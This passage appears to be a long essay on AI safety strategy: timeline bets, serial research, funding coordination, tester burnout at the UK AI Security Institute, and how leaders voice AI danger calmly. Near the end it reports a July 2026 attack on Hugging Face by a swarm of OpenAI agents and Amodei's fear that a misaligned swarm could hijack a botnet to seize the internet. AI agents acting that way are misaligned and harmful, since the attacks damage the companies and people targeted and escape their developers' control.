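Without the leverage adjustment, the degree is the better choice. The student misses the first 15%, but her higher impact makes the next 45% count as 63, compared with 60 for someone who starts work immediately. After the adjustment, the degree scores about 60 and starting immediately scores about 87. The degree would have to roughly double her yearly impact to be worth taking. tlevin writes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose".

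The degree is the worse choice if early work is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036, so the conclusion holds even if the multiplier is below three. But it still depends on early work having some advantage, and the evidence for that is thin. Tlevin adapted the numbers from a 2024 internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. He also considers a master's a fairly flexible investment. He thinks less of research aimed at late dates, because the researcher has to guess what AI will be like by then.

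The same multipliers can test whether leverage justifies a sprint. For the opening forecaster, they make a unit of work count about 4.4 times as much if AI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it arrives later. The first sprinter, who lost a year to burnout, needed a ratio of nearly six to justify sprinting, so she should still keep a steady pace. Lasting damage can be worth risking only if it is slight. Comparing arrival in two years with arrival in ten, tlevin's ratio is three. That is enough for a sprinter whose later output falls to 90% of normal, because she needed only 1.3, but a sprinter whose output falls to 70% needed 12.

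### Work that cannot start late

Option value is a good reason to do urgent work first when the other work can wait, but some of it can't. Suppose a theory takes eight steps of a year each, and every step depends on the one before. Researchers who begin in January 2027 will finish at the end of 2034, in time for AI that arrives in 2035. If they spend two years on quick projects first, they will finish at the end of 2036. Hiring ten times as many people in 2029 would not make up the lost time, because the steps can't be done in parallel.

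The introduction to a forum copy of Epoch AI's case for long timelines suggests that serial agendas have a much better chance if AI is decades away, as Ege Erdil expects. Its examples include natural abstractions, a line of research into whether different minds arrive at the same basic concepts, and making people more intelligent, which might take decades to affect who does AI research.

Careers and institutions also take time to develop. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have much more influence if AI comes later. MacAskill and Taylor cite politicians who need a term in state office before they can win a more powerful one. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China would also take years, and it would matter most if China were leading by the time AI arrived.

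A delay harms growth less than it harms strictly serial work. MacAskill and Taylor put the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. If such a group started two years late, it would be 17–36% smaller at any later date, whereas the eight-step theory would miss its deadline. So a funder who wants to put off long-term work should ask which projects would only shrink and which would fail. Delaney accepts the exception for serial work but still leans towards early dates. That is reasonable for a field whose work people can mostly do in parallel, but it offers little guidance to a researcher whose best project takes eight years.

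### Leaving unfinished research to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that it is worth working on theories that people could not put into practice for decades, because AI might finish the work if researchers run out of time. People will have to direct AI systems doing alignment research towards promising ideas. Understanding an idea well by then would help people explain it to an AI system and judge the result, so they could rely less on the system's own judgement. Nesov had in mind agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions.

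For this to work, somebody has to give the research to an AI system. Nikola Jurkovic thought that the leaders of AI companies would decide what research their AI systems did, and that they would probably ignore a theory they did not respect. He advised researchers to build credibility, prepare to supervise AI systems, and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. John Wentworth disagreed that the companies would have this much control. He said that no company had kept a large lead for long, and that if even one continued to sell access to its best models, outsiders could direct the research themselves. He therefore advised them to learn how to use AI systems well for research.

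Others doubted that outsiders would keep that access. Lucas Teixeira pointed out that companies control most of the computing power and might keep more of it for their own research. Thane Ruthenis expected companies to restrict models useful for cyberattacks, perhaps to large and wealthy customers. He added that when progress is very fast, being 90 days behind could mean using a much weaker model. Jurkovic's advice is safer because a respected theory can still help if access closes, and little is lost by working to make it respected if access stays open.

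Nesov received two opposing replies on the Alignment Forum, a more specialised site that shares posts with LessWrong. David Manheim strongly agreed with Nesov and said people were treating the outcome they thought most likely as certain. He thought an early form of AGI could arrive soon while superintelligence took much longer, and that aligning the early AGI would not necessarily make superintelligence safe. Long-term research could then still matter after an early breakthrough.

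Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably reduce the usefulness of such research about tenfold. He conceded that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but argued that writing it takes time away from testing current models or working on policy. He added that the theory might be wrong and mislead AI researchers. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in believing that their work will still matter.

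He did not say how he got the factor of ten, but a rough example shows why the factor matters. Suppose a theoretical project does 10 units of good if people have time to finish it, while a practical project does 5 units no matter when AI arrives.

| What the unfinished theory is worth if AI comes early | The theory is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
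| 1 unit, after a tenfold cut | 56% |
| 5 units, after a twofold cut | 100% |

If Charbel-Raphaël is right, handing work over to AI hardly changes the decision, and the theorist's choice is justified only if AI has a good chance of arriving late. If the cut is only twofold, she need not worry much about when AI arrives. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that could settle which view is closer to the truth, such as a test of whether AI systems do better alignment research when they start from a half-finished theory. Until someone runs such a test, theorists can improve their odds by writing down what would count as success and which approaches have already failed, which would also help human successors.

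### When every funder backs the same ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, thinks slow projects can go unfunded even if everyone's forecast is correct. Each funder looks at the same forecast and supports only the few projects it ranks highest. If nobody checks what the others are funding, fast projects get more money than they can use well and projects that need 30 years get none. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, so funders see few good ones to support.

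Ten funders with $1 million each could make this mistake even if they agreed about everything, including a 70% chance that AI will come early and a 30% chance that it will come late. Fast projects help only if it comes early, and slow projects only if it comes late. If AI comes when a type of project can help, the first million spent on that type does 10 units of good, the second does 5, the third 3.3, and so on. A funder who ignores the others expects 7 units from a fast project and 3 from a slow one, so all ten choose fast projects, for an expected total of about 20.5 units. If three of them had chosen slow projects, the expected total would have been about 23.6, or 15% more.

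If effort counts for more when AI comes soon, the best split shifts toward fast projects but still includes some slow ones. If fast projects did three times as much good, nine of the ten funders should support them, but the tenth would still do more good with a slow project, adding 3 units instead of 2.1. Too many funders could also choose slow work, since a funder who notices that nobody supports it may not know that several others have just noticed the same thing.

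These returns are invented, and the case for slow projects fails if even the best of them have poor returns. It is also unclear whether the field is making the mistake Benson-Tilsen describes. Multiplier is unsure whether the field's current spread of work differs much from what its leverage figures imply, while Ord suspects that specialists neglect slow projects. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort currently goes towards each range of possible AI arrival dates, which would give the next funder more information than another forecast.

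## Stress and pacing inside AI safety organisations

Researchers who develop theories can choose which arrival date to aim for, but people who test AI models before release must meet a date chosen by an AI company. Some of these testers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government launched in 2023. The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several AISI employees were on sick leave because of stress ("AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society").

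### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

According to SBS, a South Korean broadcaster that summarised the report, these employees were also receiving counselling. In *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) cites four people who said that tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly AI was spreading and improving had lowered morale and burned people out. The Ukrainian news site Babel calls them four more people, which would mean they were not among the sources who revealed the sick leave. None of these accounts names them.

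Neither SBS nor Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a summary in a Russian newspaper, includes a reply from AISI. Two weeks earlier, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* had quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson who called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". The spokesperson was responding to warnings about AI and doubts about AISI's access to new models, and did not address how staff were coping, since even a well-funded team can have too much to do in the three weeks before a launch.

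Sick leave is more definite than low morale, and four people who agree about its causes are better evidence than one. But "several" is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the workforce. Five people would be 1% of a staff of 500 but 5% of a staff of 100. The summaries also don't compare AISI with other government bodies that do urgent work, so the report can't show that testing AI is unusually hard on people.

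The evidence about AI companies is thinner. SBS reports that an unnamed Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many people were resigning or taking sick leave for their mental health, but this is one person's impression. The Financial Times also counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the past two years while expressing concern about safety. That is roughly six a year across three companies, and people who resign in protest may not be burned out.

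### Workload, fear, lack of control and doubts about the employer

The reports mention at least four causes of distress, and time off would help with some much more than others.

| Cause | Example | What rest or shorter hours could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | AISI staff had little time to test models before release | Relieve it, if someone also cuts the work or adds people |
| Fear of the technology | New models alarmed AISI's specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry | Give them some distance from it, without making AI any safer |
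| Loss of control | A DeepMind employee could not know how others would use the company's systems | Very little |
| Doubts about the employer | An Anthropic researcher resigned because he thought the company was acting irresponsibly | Give people time to decide whether to stay |

A former AISI researcher, explaining the fear to the Financial Times, said that models could now find flaws in code that people had missed and create viruses that don't occur in nature, and that colleagues kept asking whether anything could stop this. Testers are among the first to see such results, and because their job is to find dangerous abilities, succeeding at it may frighten them. Managers could limit how long anyone spends on the most alarming tests, which might help more than a four-day week spent on the same material.

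The fear may be worse when testers can't tell whether their findings will change anything. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A tester who discovers a serious danger therefore can't be sure that her report will delay the launch. In the job demands–resources model, this would be a lack of both control and feedback. AISI could easily tell each team what a developer changed because of the team's work, although some answers might be discouraging.

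The DeepMind employee's worry about control was broader. In April, Google staff had protested about the use of AI models in the US Defense Department's classified military work, and the employee thought people who build AI systems risk their mental health because they don't know how others will use those systems. A four-day week would give such a person no more say over that use. Clear limits on how customers may use the models might help, if employees believed the company would keep to them.

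Doubts about the employer are clearest in the public resignations. Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race". In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he also describes his former colleagues as frightened.

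Fear of AI and doubts about an employer don't always go together. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was trying its best. He and Coxon both take the danger extremely seriously but disagree about whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly, and time off would not resolve that disagreement.

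Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February. In his resignation letter, quoted in The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns in the same week. A lighter workload would not have addressed the complaint in Sharma's letter, though he might also have been tired.

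The case of Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, is harder to classify because the strain he described could reflect long hours as well as fear of AI. In February he wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", and asked what would be left for people to do once AI became too good. Later in the year he left OpenAI and went home to Vietnam. SBS reports that he then described declining mental health as real, miserable and frightening, and as part of the sacrifice involved in building something extremely intelligent.

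These causes can also make one another worse. Someone who has just finished a run of deadlines may judge her employer more harshly than she would after two weeks away, or may be too tired to look for another job. She should probably take a proper holiday before deciding whether to resign.

According to Kommersant, a former AISI employee described another possible cause to the Financial Times: people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful, and sometimes toxic, culture and management style. This is one anonymous account, but it is plausible, because a manager with that belief will find it hard to tell anyone that a task can wait. Staff may then work long hours even where the official policy is generous.

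### Leaving protection to the individual

Someone warned a friend who had just joined an organisation working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) that it was not trying to protect its staff from burnout, and later shared the advice online. The adviser described the organisation as fast-moving and ambitious, with staff who had short timelines, and said the friend would have to decide how much protection she needed and provide it herself. The adviser did not name the organisation, and thought the same advice would probably apply to similar ones.

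A reader objected that burnout is common and devastating, so an employer was surely wrong to make no effort to prevent it, and added that prevention doesn't have to mean telling people to work less. The reply was that the organisation was surely doing something, but that preventing burnout would often come second when it competed with other uses of a manager's time. That sounds realistic, but it was a guess about an unnamed employer and isn't evidence of how AI safety organisations in general behave.

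One reasonable argument for letting people choose their own hours is that some can work 60 hours a week for years while others struggle at 45, and a new employee knows her own history better than her manager does. The discussion included a comparison with corporate law and medical training, where people also work long hours for years. The medical example is less reassuring than it sounds, because interns had more car crashes after extended shifts.

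The arrangement works badly when the problem is the amount of work rather than how someone organises her week. An employee can turn off her email at seven, but she usually can't postpone a launch, hire a colleague or cancel a test. Toner's overload at Open Philanthropy was this kind of problem.

Leaving protection to individuals also means that each person has to notice their own exhaustion, which gets harder as they get more tired. New employees are in the worst position because they don't yet know which deadlines are real and may not want to be the first to leave the office. An employer could deal with much of this without setting anyone's hours. For example, a manager might ask each employee once a month which task they would drop, and then cancel some of those tasks.

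The adviser also warned that work, housing, dating, friendship and social life are entwined for many people in this field, and suggested that people consider how such arrangements had gone for them before. Someone with a history of bitter break-ups, or of clashes with housemates or colleagues, should probably keep these areas more separate. The adviser added that people who don't work together now may end up in the same management chain within six months or a year.

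Close personal ties in AI safety can become reporting relationships more easily than people expect. Suppose a researcher has five close ties in the field, including her partner and her housemates, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming her manager or reporting to her within a year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If a housemate becomes her manager and she needs to refuse work or take sick leave, she may have to explain it to someone who also decides whether she can keep her room.

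Living with colleagues also makes it harder to rest. Leaving a laptop at the office does little good if housemates are discussing test results over dinner. But living far from anyone else in AI safety can be isolating, so a researcher might live with colleagues and keep a few close friends outside the field, or live with people outside the field and keep a few close friends in it.

Someone who has shared a house with colleagues before can use that experience as a guide. A 23-year-old in her first job has little experience to draw on, so she could begin with the arrangement that is easier to undo, such as renting a room elsewhere for six months before moving in with her team.

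### What AISI promises its staff

The AI Security Institute's published terms are more generous than the warning about the unnamed organisation would suggest. Its *Careers* page lists at least 25 days of annual leave, eight public holidays, three days off for volunteering and five for learning. An employee who took all of them would spend about 44 weeks a year on ordinary work. The institute also offers hybrid working and generous paid parental leave.

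The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job advert, offers "extra team-wide breaks" but doesn't specify how many or when. After a team-wide break, unlike after ordinary leave, nobody comes back to a week of messages from colleagues who kept working. But the break helps only if the team still takes it when a developer delivers a new model the day before.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which advertises flexible working, including job sharing, homeworking and compressed hours. Compressed hours can give someone a free day every week, but they don't reduce the amount of work. A 37-hour week would become four days of nine and a quarter hours. This would suit someone who needs time with their children more than someone who is already exhausted by the afternoon.

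Most of these promises concern the year as a whole. Neither the careers page nor the advert mentions a limit on hours before a model's release, time off afterwards or extra staff to cover absences. They don't mention counselling either, although the employees on sick leave were receiving some. AISI may have internal rules on all of this that its recruitment material leaves out.

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for someone to manage the delivery of its model evaluations, it asked for a person who "thrives under pressure" and could work quickly to tight deadlines. On its careers page, AISI says it is looking for "mission-first owners" who see what needs doing and take responsibility for it. Those are sensible qualities for the job, but asking for them will probably attract some people who find it hard to refuse work.

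Policy and reported practice conflict most clearly over deadlines. AISI promises researchers freedom from "product pressure" and sells no product itself, but its testers still have to work to companies' release dates. The promise may be accurate for researchers with long-term projects. The *Expression of Interest*, for example, is for people who want to build AI agent controls that will be needed more than a year from now.

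The other comparisons are less conclusive. AISI describes its staff as supportive, whereas one former employee spoke of a culture that could become toxic, and both could be true of different teams. An organisation with a good leave policy can also have staff on sick leave. To find out whether the policy works, AISI would have to check how many of their 25 days of leave staff take, and whether those who test models take fewer than other staff. It could publish both figures without identifying anyone.

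### Staffing for a release date

A hypothetical example shows why rest is partly a staffing problem. A team of ten tests each new model, which takes 200 person-days of work. The developer gives them three weeks, or 15 working days each, and their normal week is 37.5 hours. The table assumes that an hour at the end of a long day is as productive as any other, so it overstates how much people get done in longer weeks.

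| Situation | Hours a week for each person testing |
|---|---|
| Ten people and three weeks | 50 |
| One of the ten keeps to normal hours | 51 for the other nine |
| Two of the ten are on sick leave | 62.5 for the other eight |
| The model arrives a week late and the release date stays the same | 75 |
| The developer allows a fourth week | 37.5 |
| Four more people join the team | 36 |
| The team drops a quarter of the tests | 37.5 |

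When one person on a team of ten limits her hours, each colleague's load rises by a little over an hour a week. That increase is small, but the other nine can't all limit their hours too without leaving the tests unfinished. Sick leave has a much larger effect. When two people are away, the other eight have to work 62.5 hours a week each, which makes a third more likely to fall ill.

A rota can help when busy periods are far enough apart. Each tester in the example does five extra days of work during the three weeks. If a new model comes every six weeks, she can take a week off afterwards and still have two weeks for other work. If one comes every four weeks, testing fills all her normal hours, leaving none for research, training or a holiday. The team then needs more people, fewer tests or fewer models.

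AISI was busy in late 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the start of September and was testing the next group of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in October. It also couldn't be sure when models would arrive. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That kind of delay produces the 75-hour week in the table if the release date doesn't move.

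The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has since given AISI an additional £120 million, announced on 24 October. AISI pays most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, so a tenth of the new money would employ about 90 people for a year at £115,000 plus pension contributions.

The money will take time to reduce workloads. Technical applicants go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and some roles need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. New testers then have to learn the work, often from colleagues who are already too busy. An organisation that starts recruiting only once its staff are exhausted will have to get through several more releases with the same team.

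AISI has also taken on new tasks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, help companies with independent evaluation and offer its expertise to other countries. Few other governments could share this work. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's.

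Companies can relieve the pressure faster than recruitment can, because they control the dates. The team in the example needs only one more week. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A delay like that doesn't help outside testers if they still receive the model three weeks before release, because they have no more time to test it.

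Kommersant argues that people have to catch dangerous behaviour that automated checks miss, so losing experienced staff weakens independent testing just when new models are most likely to have undiscovered faults. It offers no evidence that tired testers at AISI have missed anything. But nurses make more errors on very long shifts, and evaluators reading transcripts late into the evening could plausibly do the same. If so, testers working a 62.5-hour week could complete every planned test and still give a developer false confidence.

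When a team can't get more time or more people, its managers should decide before testing starts which tests to leave out, and tell the developer and ministers what the team didn't test. Otherwise the testers will have to make that choice in the last few days, when they are most tired.

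## Leaders who stay calm without playing down the danger

A manager can cut a quarter of her team's tests and still wear the team out if she talks as though missing the deadline for the rest would be catastrophic. Several writers therefore want prominent people to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is, while behaving as steadily as they want others to.

### Settling in for a long effort

A leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody should imagine they can save the world alone. Averting disaster will take many people who each do a small part, and even they may fail. In the leader's view, people who think about the danger constantly and refuse to live normally are only struggling with themselves, though they may feel that they are fighting the danger. The leader added that their friends make it harder for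 them to stop by mistaking urgency for seriousness.

The post also claims that urgency makes people less useful. PauseAI US's supporters often get frustrated with protests, which need a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a viral video, which takes one person a few days but usually achieves little. Some have accused the campaigner of not taking AI seriously for planning three to six years further ahead than they do. The campaigner suspects that many people tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, after which they will have either succeeded or died. Some become so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying. Anyone who feels that way needs help from a doctor or someone close to them, not just a calmer leader.

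One commenter asked whether this meant giving up on scenarios where AI arrives soonest. The person who replied asked whether people in a panic were really working on those scenarios, or talking themselves out of real work because it would take too long. They added that if nothing could succeed within three years, people should switch to slower work, but did not claim that nothing could. The reply leaves out people who do useful short projects without panicking, such as the METR investigators who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

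The post's better answer is that the longer strategy should produce benefits along the way. If AI arrives after three years, a six-year campaign that achieves a sixth of its good each year will have achieved half of it, whereas Ord's five-year book would have achieved almost nothing.

### How fear and calm spread

A LessWrong user who was concerned about AI but not panicking made a video to try to pass on some of that calm. The user speaks calmly in Finnish, with English subtitles, in a single low-quality take. The user left it unpolished partly on purpose, since someone in no hurry doesn't need a perfect recording.

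The accompanying post argues that people panic at least partly because those around them do. Frightened people post about their fear, while calm people often see no reason to post, so the community looks more frightened than it is. If everyone were in the same room, they would notice how many people were calm.

For example, if 10% of a forum's readers are badly frightened and each posts five times as often as a calm reader, they write 36% of the posts. A forum could check whether frightened readers are overrepresented by asking a random sample of readers how they feel and comparing the answers with what people post. Even if they are overrepresented, they could still be right about AI.

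There is decent evidence that moods spread within teams. *Emotional Contagion in Groups* (Barsade, 2012) describes research on nurses and accountants in which teammates' moods were related even after accounting for shared work problems. A study of professional cricketers found the same after accounting for how the match was going. In meetings of 70 very different work groups, moods converged more when membership was stable, when people depended on one another, and when the group had norms about managing moods. A testing team is more likely to meet those conditions than strangers on a forum. It is still hard to rule out every shared cause, because two testers may both become frightened after reading the same result.

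The most relevant evidence for leaders is a controlled study. *The contagious leader* (Sy, Côté and Saavedra, 2005) compared groups whose leaders were in a positive mood with groups whose leaders were in a negative one. When the leader was in a positive mood, members felt better and the group coordinated its work more but put in less effort.

That last result is awkward for anyone who wants leaders to be both calm and urgent. The groups may have eased off because their leader seemed content, or better coordination may have left them with less to do. An organisation whose staff keep duplicating one another's work might accept less effort in return for better coordination, but one that needs many routine checks done within days might not.

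The study also compared good moods with bad ones, not calm with alarm, and a leader can be calm but sad, or cheerful but frantic. A director's good mood doesn't change the test results that frightened her staff. The study supports the claim that a leader's mood affects the people she works with, but it provides little evidence that staff do better safety work under calm leaders.

Other people's calm can make someone feel worse. In Alberto's *I Have Been Writing About AI For 6 Years*, an AI commentator describes walking through Lucerne, looking up from a phone full of warnings at smiling passers-by, and feeling an urge to scream. Their calm didn't comfort him, presumably because they did not seem to know what he knew. Someone who had read the same warnings and was still smiling might have reassured him. A calm leader therefore has good reason to talk openly about the danger, since frightened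 colleagues may otherwise conclude that she hasn't understood it.

The calmness video helped at least one person, who lived alone in Sweden and had been stressed about AI for days. Another reader wanted more panic, especially in the mainstream media, and thought panic was the best chance of preventing extinction. The video's maker was inclined to agree that the public could use more alarm, but thought many LessWrong readers were already far more alarmed than was useful. Ideally, people would be frightened once, long enough to turn their attention to AI, and then calm down so they could think. This advice fits Smith's complaint that prolonged fear exhausts people.

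People can stay calm while moving fast and taking the danger seriously. One commenter believed that people would succeed only by sprinting immediately, but still thought they should do it calmly. Another LessWrong user worried that their lack of panic might mean they didn't really believe in the danger. When they tried to picture the worst, they felt something closer to quiet sadness than fear.

### The case for visible alarm

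People use one another's faces as evidence. A new employee might think her organisation's latest test results are equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If she expects her director to look calm 20% of the time when results are dangerous and 70% of the time when they are harmless, seeing a calm face lowers her estimate of danger from 50% to 22%. If she knows the director looks calm 90% of the time either way, her estimate stays at 50%.

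A director known for staying calm doesn't mislead her staff by being calm, because they know her habits. But she can't warn them by looking worried, so she has to tell them about the danger. The public doesn't know her habits and is more likely to take her calm as reassurance. She can't easily solve this by showing alarm in public and staying calm at work, because her staff will see her public appearances too.

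Some calming messages are reassurance. *You will be OK*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies and societies should worry about even unlikely catastrophes, but that individuals should take sensible precautions, as they do by wearing a seat belt, and then put the danger out of mind. It notes that a generation of Americans and Russians got on with their lives despite a real chance of nuclear war. This is good advice for someone with no influence over AI, but the head of an AI company is supposed to worry. The title also promises more than the argument supports. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, could follow the advice himself, but he couldn't honestly tell anyone that they will be OK.

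Leaders can be honest about the danger without exaggerating it. In *cutting ai safety down to size*, Holly, who runs PauseAI US, sees a real possibility that advanced AI will turn out fine by accident. She still thinks people should try to pause or regulate it, because catastrophe doesn't have to be certain to justify trying. A leader who says this gives staff an accurate reason to work hard without asking them to feel doomed.

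The public resignations of September 2026 are the best recent argument for showing alarm. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic had drawn public attention to AI safety. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that Coxon's post "broke containment", reaching people far outside the field, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers.

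Alarm drew attention partly because of other things happening at the time, though. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sun thought later reports that it was much worse than people had realised added to the momentum. Many people were already angry about data centres, and she thought Senator Bernie Sanders had probably done more than anyone to persuade the left that the risk was real. People in AI safety had been warning of extinction for years without reaching such a large audience, and a frightened resignation letter might have attracted much less attention a year earlier.

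Visible alarm may also make it easier for colleagues to be honest. In October, Zvi's *AI #189* described a "preference cascade", in which people say what they had kept to themselves once others have spoken. His examples included another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. If he is right, a composed director could unintentionally keep her staff quiet, because each may think they are the only one worried. Speaking out was also risky, as Zvi reported that opponents were trying to stop the cascade with personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety.

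This suggests that a leader who stays calm should make it easy for others to show alarm. At a team meeting, she could say that she thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, ask the others for their estimates, and make clear that nobody has to feel as calm as she does.

### An extreme warning without panic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its companion website, the page *Are you saying we should panic?* answers that government officials should take the problem seriously, but that panic would not help. It says panic is not how society survived fascism in the Second World War or the nuclear threat in the Cold War, and that preventing superintelligence will take cooperation, "level heads, and mature communication".

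The page also rejects violence. Some sceptics ask why its authors, if they are sincere, haven't attacked AI researchers. The page answers that attacks would poison the debate and make international agreement harder to reach. Giving up one's conscience to commit a desperate act does not make the act effective.

This is a clear example of stating an extreme danger while asking for restraint. The historical comparison is weaker than the argument about violence, because surviving a danger does not show which attitudes helped. Wartime Britain also made enormous sacrifices, so refusing to panic is compatible with working very hard. The page is about how society should respond, and it has little advice for readers who lose sleep over the book.

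In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky writes that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he usually credits "a great distaste for drama" and remembering that it isn't about him. The second part resembles the PauseAI US campaigner's advice not to act as if everything depends on you. But Yudkowsky doubts that even a fuller answer would help other people. If his steadiness comes mostly from temperament, junior researchers who try to copy it may only learn to hide their fear.

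### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive published a milder warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It begins with the good AI might do, including curing most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer. He then writes that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

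He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't treat this as OpenAI's problem alone, and admits that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

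The essay's tone stays even. Anthropic's chief executive names a danger, says how soon it might arrive, and then turns to what companies and governments could do. He starts with a step Anthropic is taking without waiting for anyone else, under which outside evaluators would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. A worried employee could learn from the essay both what her chief executive fears and what he plans to do next. Still, the scenario he uses to explain his concern is much milder than the one to which Hubinger gave a probability of over 10%.

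Amodei's follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), could more easily be accused of playing down the danger. It calls this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Amodei objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because what people do changes the odds. This view could help people who build or test AI feel less helpless, as long as their own work does change the odds.

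Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and says Amodei asserts without argument that AI can be made safe.

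Both think that one of Amodei's claims is wrong or unsupported, and neither asks him to sound more frightened, which would not fix the claim. If Lifland is right about what safety requires, "very small" is falsely reassuring, however grave the rest of the essay is.

### Slowing AI and slowing staff

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. They would keep training models. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likens a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting a car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Pacing in this sense is separate from how hard people work. A company could pace its models while its safety staff worked 70 hours a week, and a safety researcher who took Sundays off would not slow the next model by doing so.

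A slower schedule could still make the work easier, as a fourth week did for the ten testers in the earlier example, but Amodei wants companies to use the extra time for more safety work. He describes embedded evaluators as part of a push to "redouble efforts" on safety, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment, interpretability and testing among the areas that would get more resources. If the ten testers' checks grew by half, their week would rise from 37.5 hours to about 56, more than the 50 they worked before the extra week was added. Five more testers would bring it back to 37.5, and a company with the same problem could reassign some of the researchers who work on making models more capable.

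Slowing down might also relieve some of the fear that shorter hours don't, because testers would have more reason to believe that a serious finding could delay a launch.

### How people received Amodei's message

Amodei's rivals welcomed his essay. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said his company would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path.

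The American and Chinese reactions were hostile. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A measured tone may have helped competitors agree, but it did not persuade governments that believed they were in a race.

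Commentators often paid more attention to Amodei's motives than to his tone. Alberto found that reactions ranged from calling his proposal a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to saying it went nowhere near far enough. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the wish to slow down might be sincere but pointed out that the extra time would also help the leading companies. Coxon was harder to accuse of self-interest because he had given up his job.

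In *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the Argentine news site Infobae found that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed from him only over the remedy. It complained that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it, while any real slowdown depended on rivals and governments. The company's six-week delay in November answers part of that complaint.

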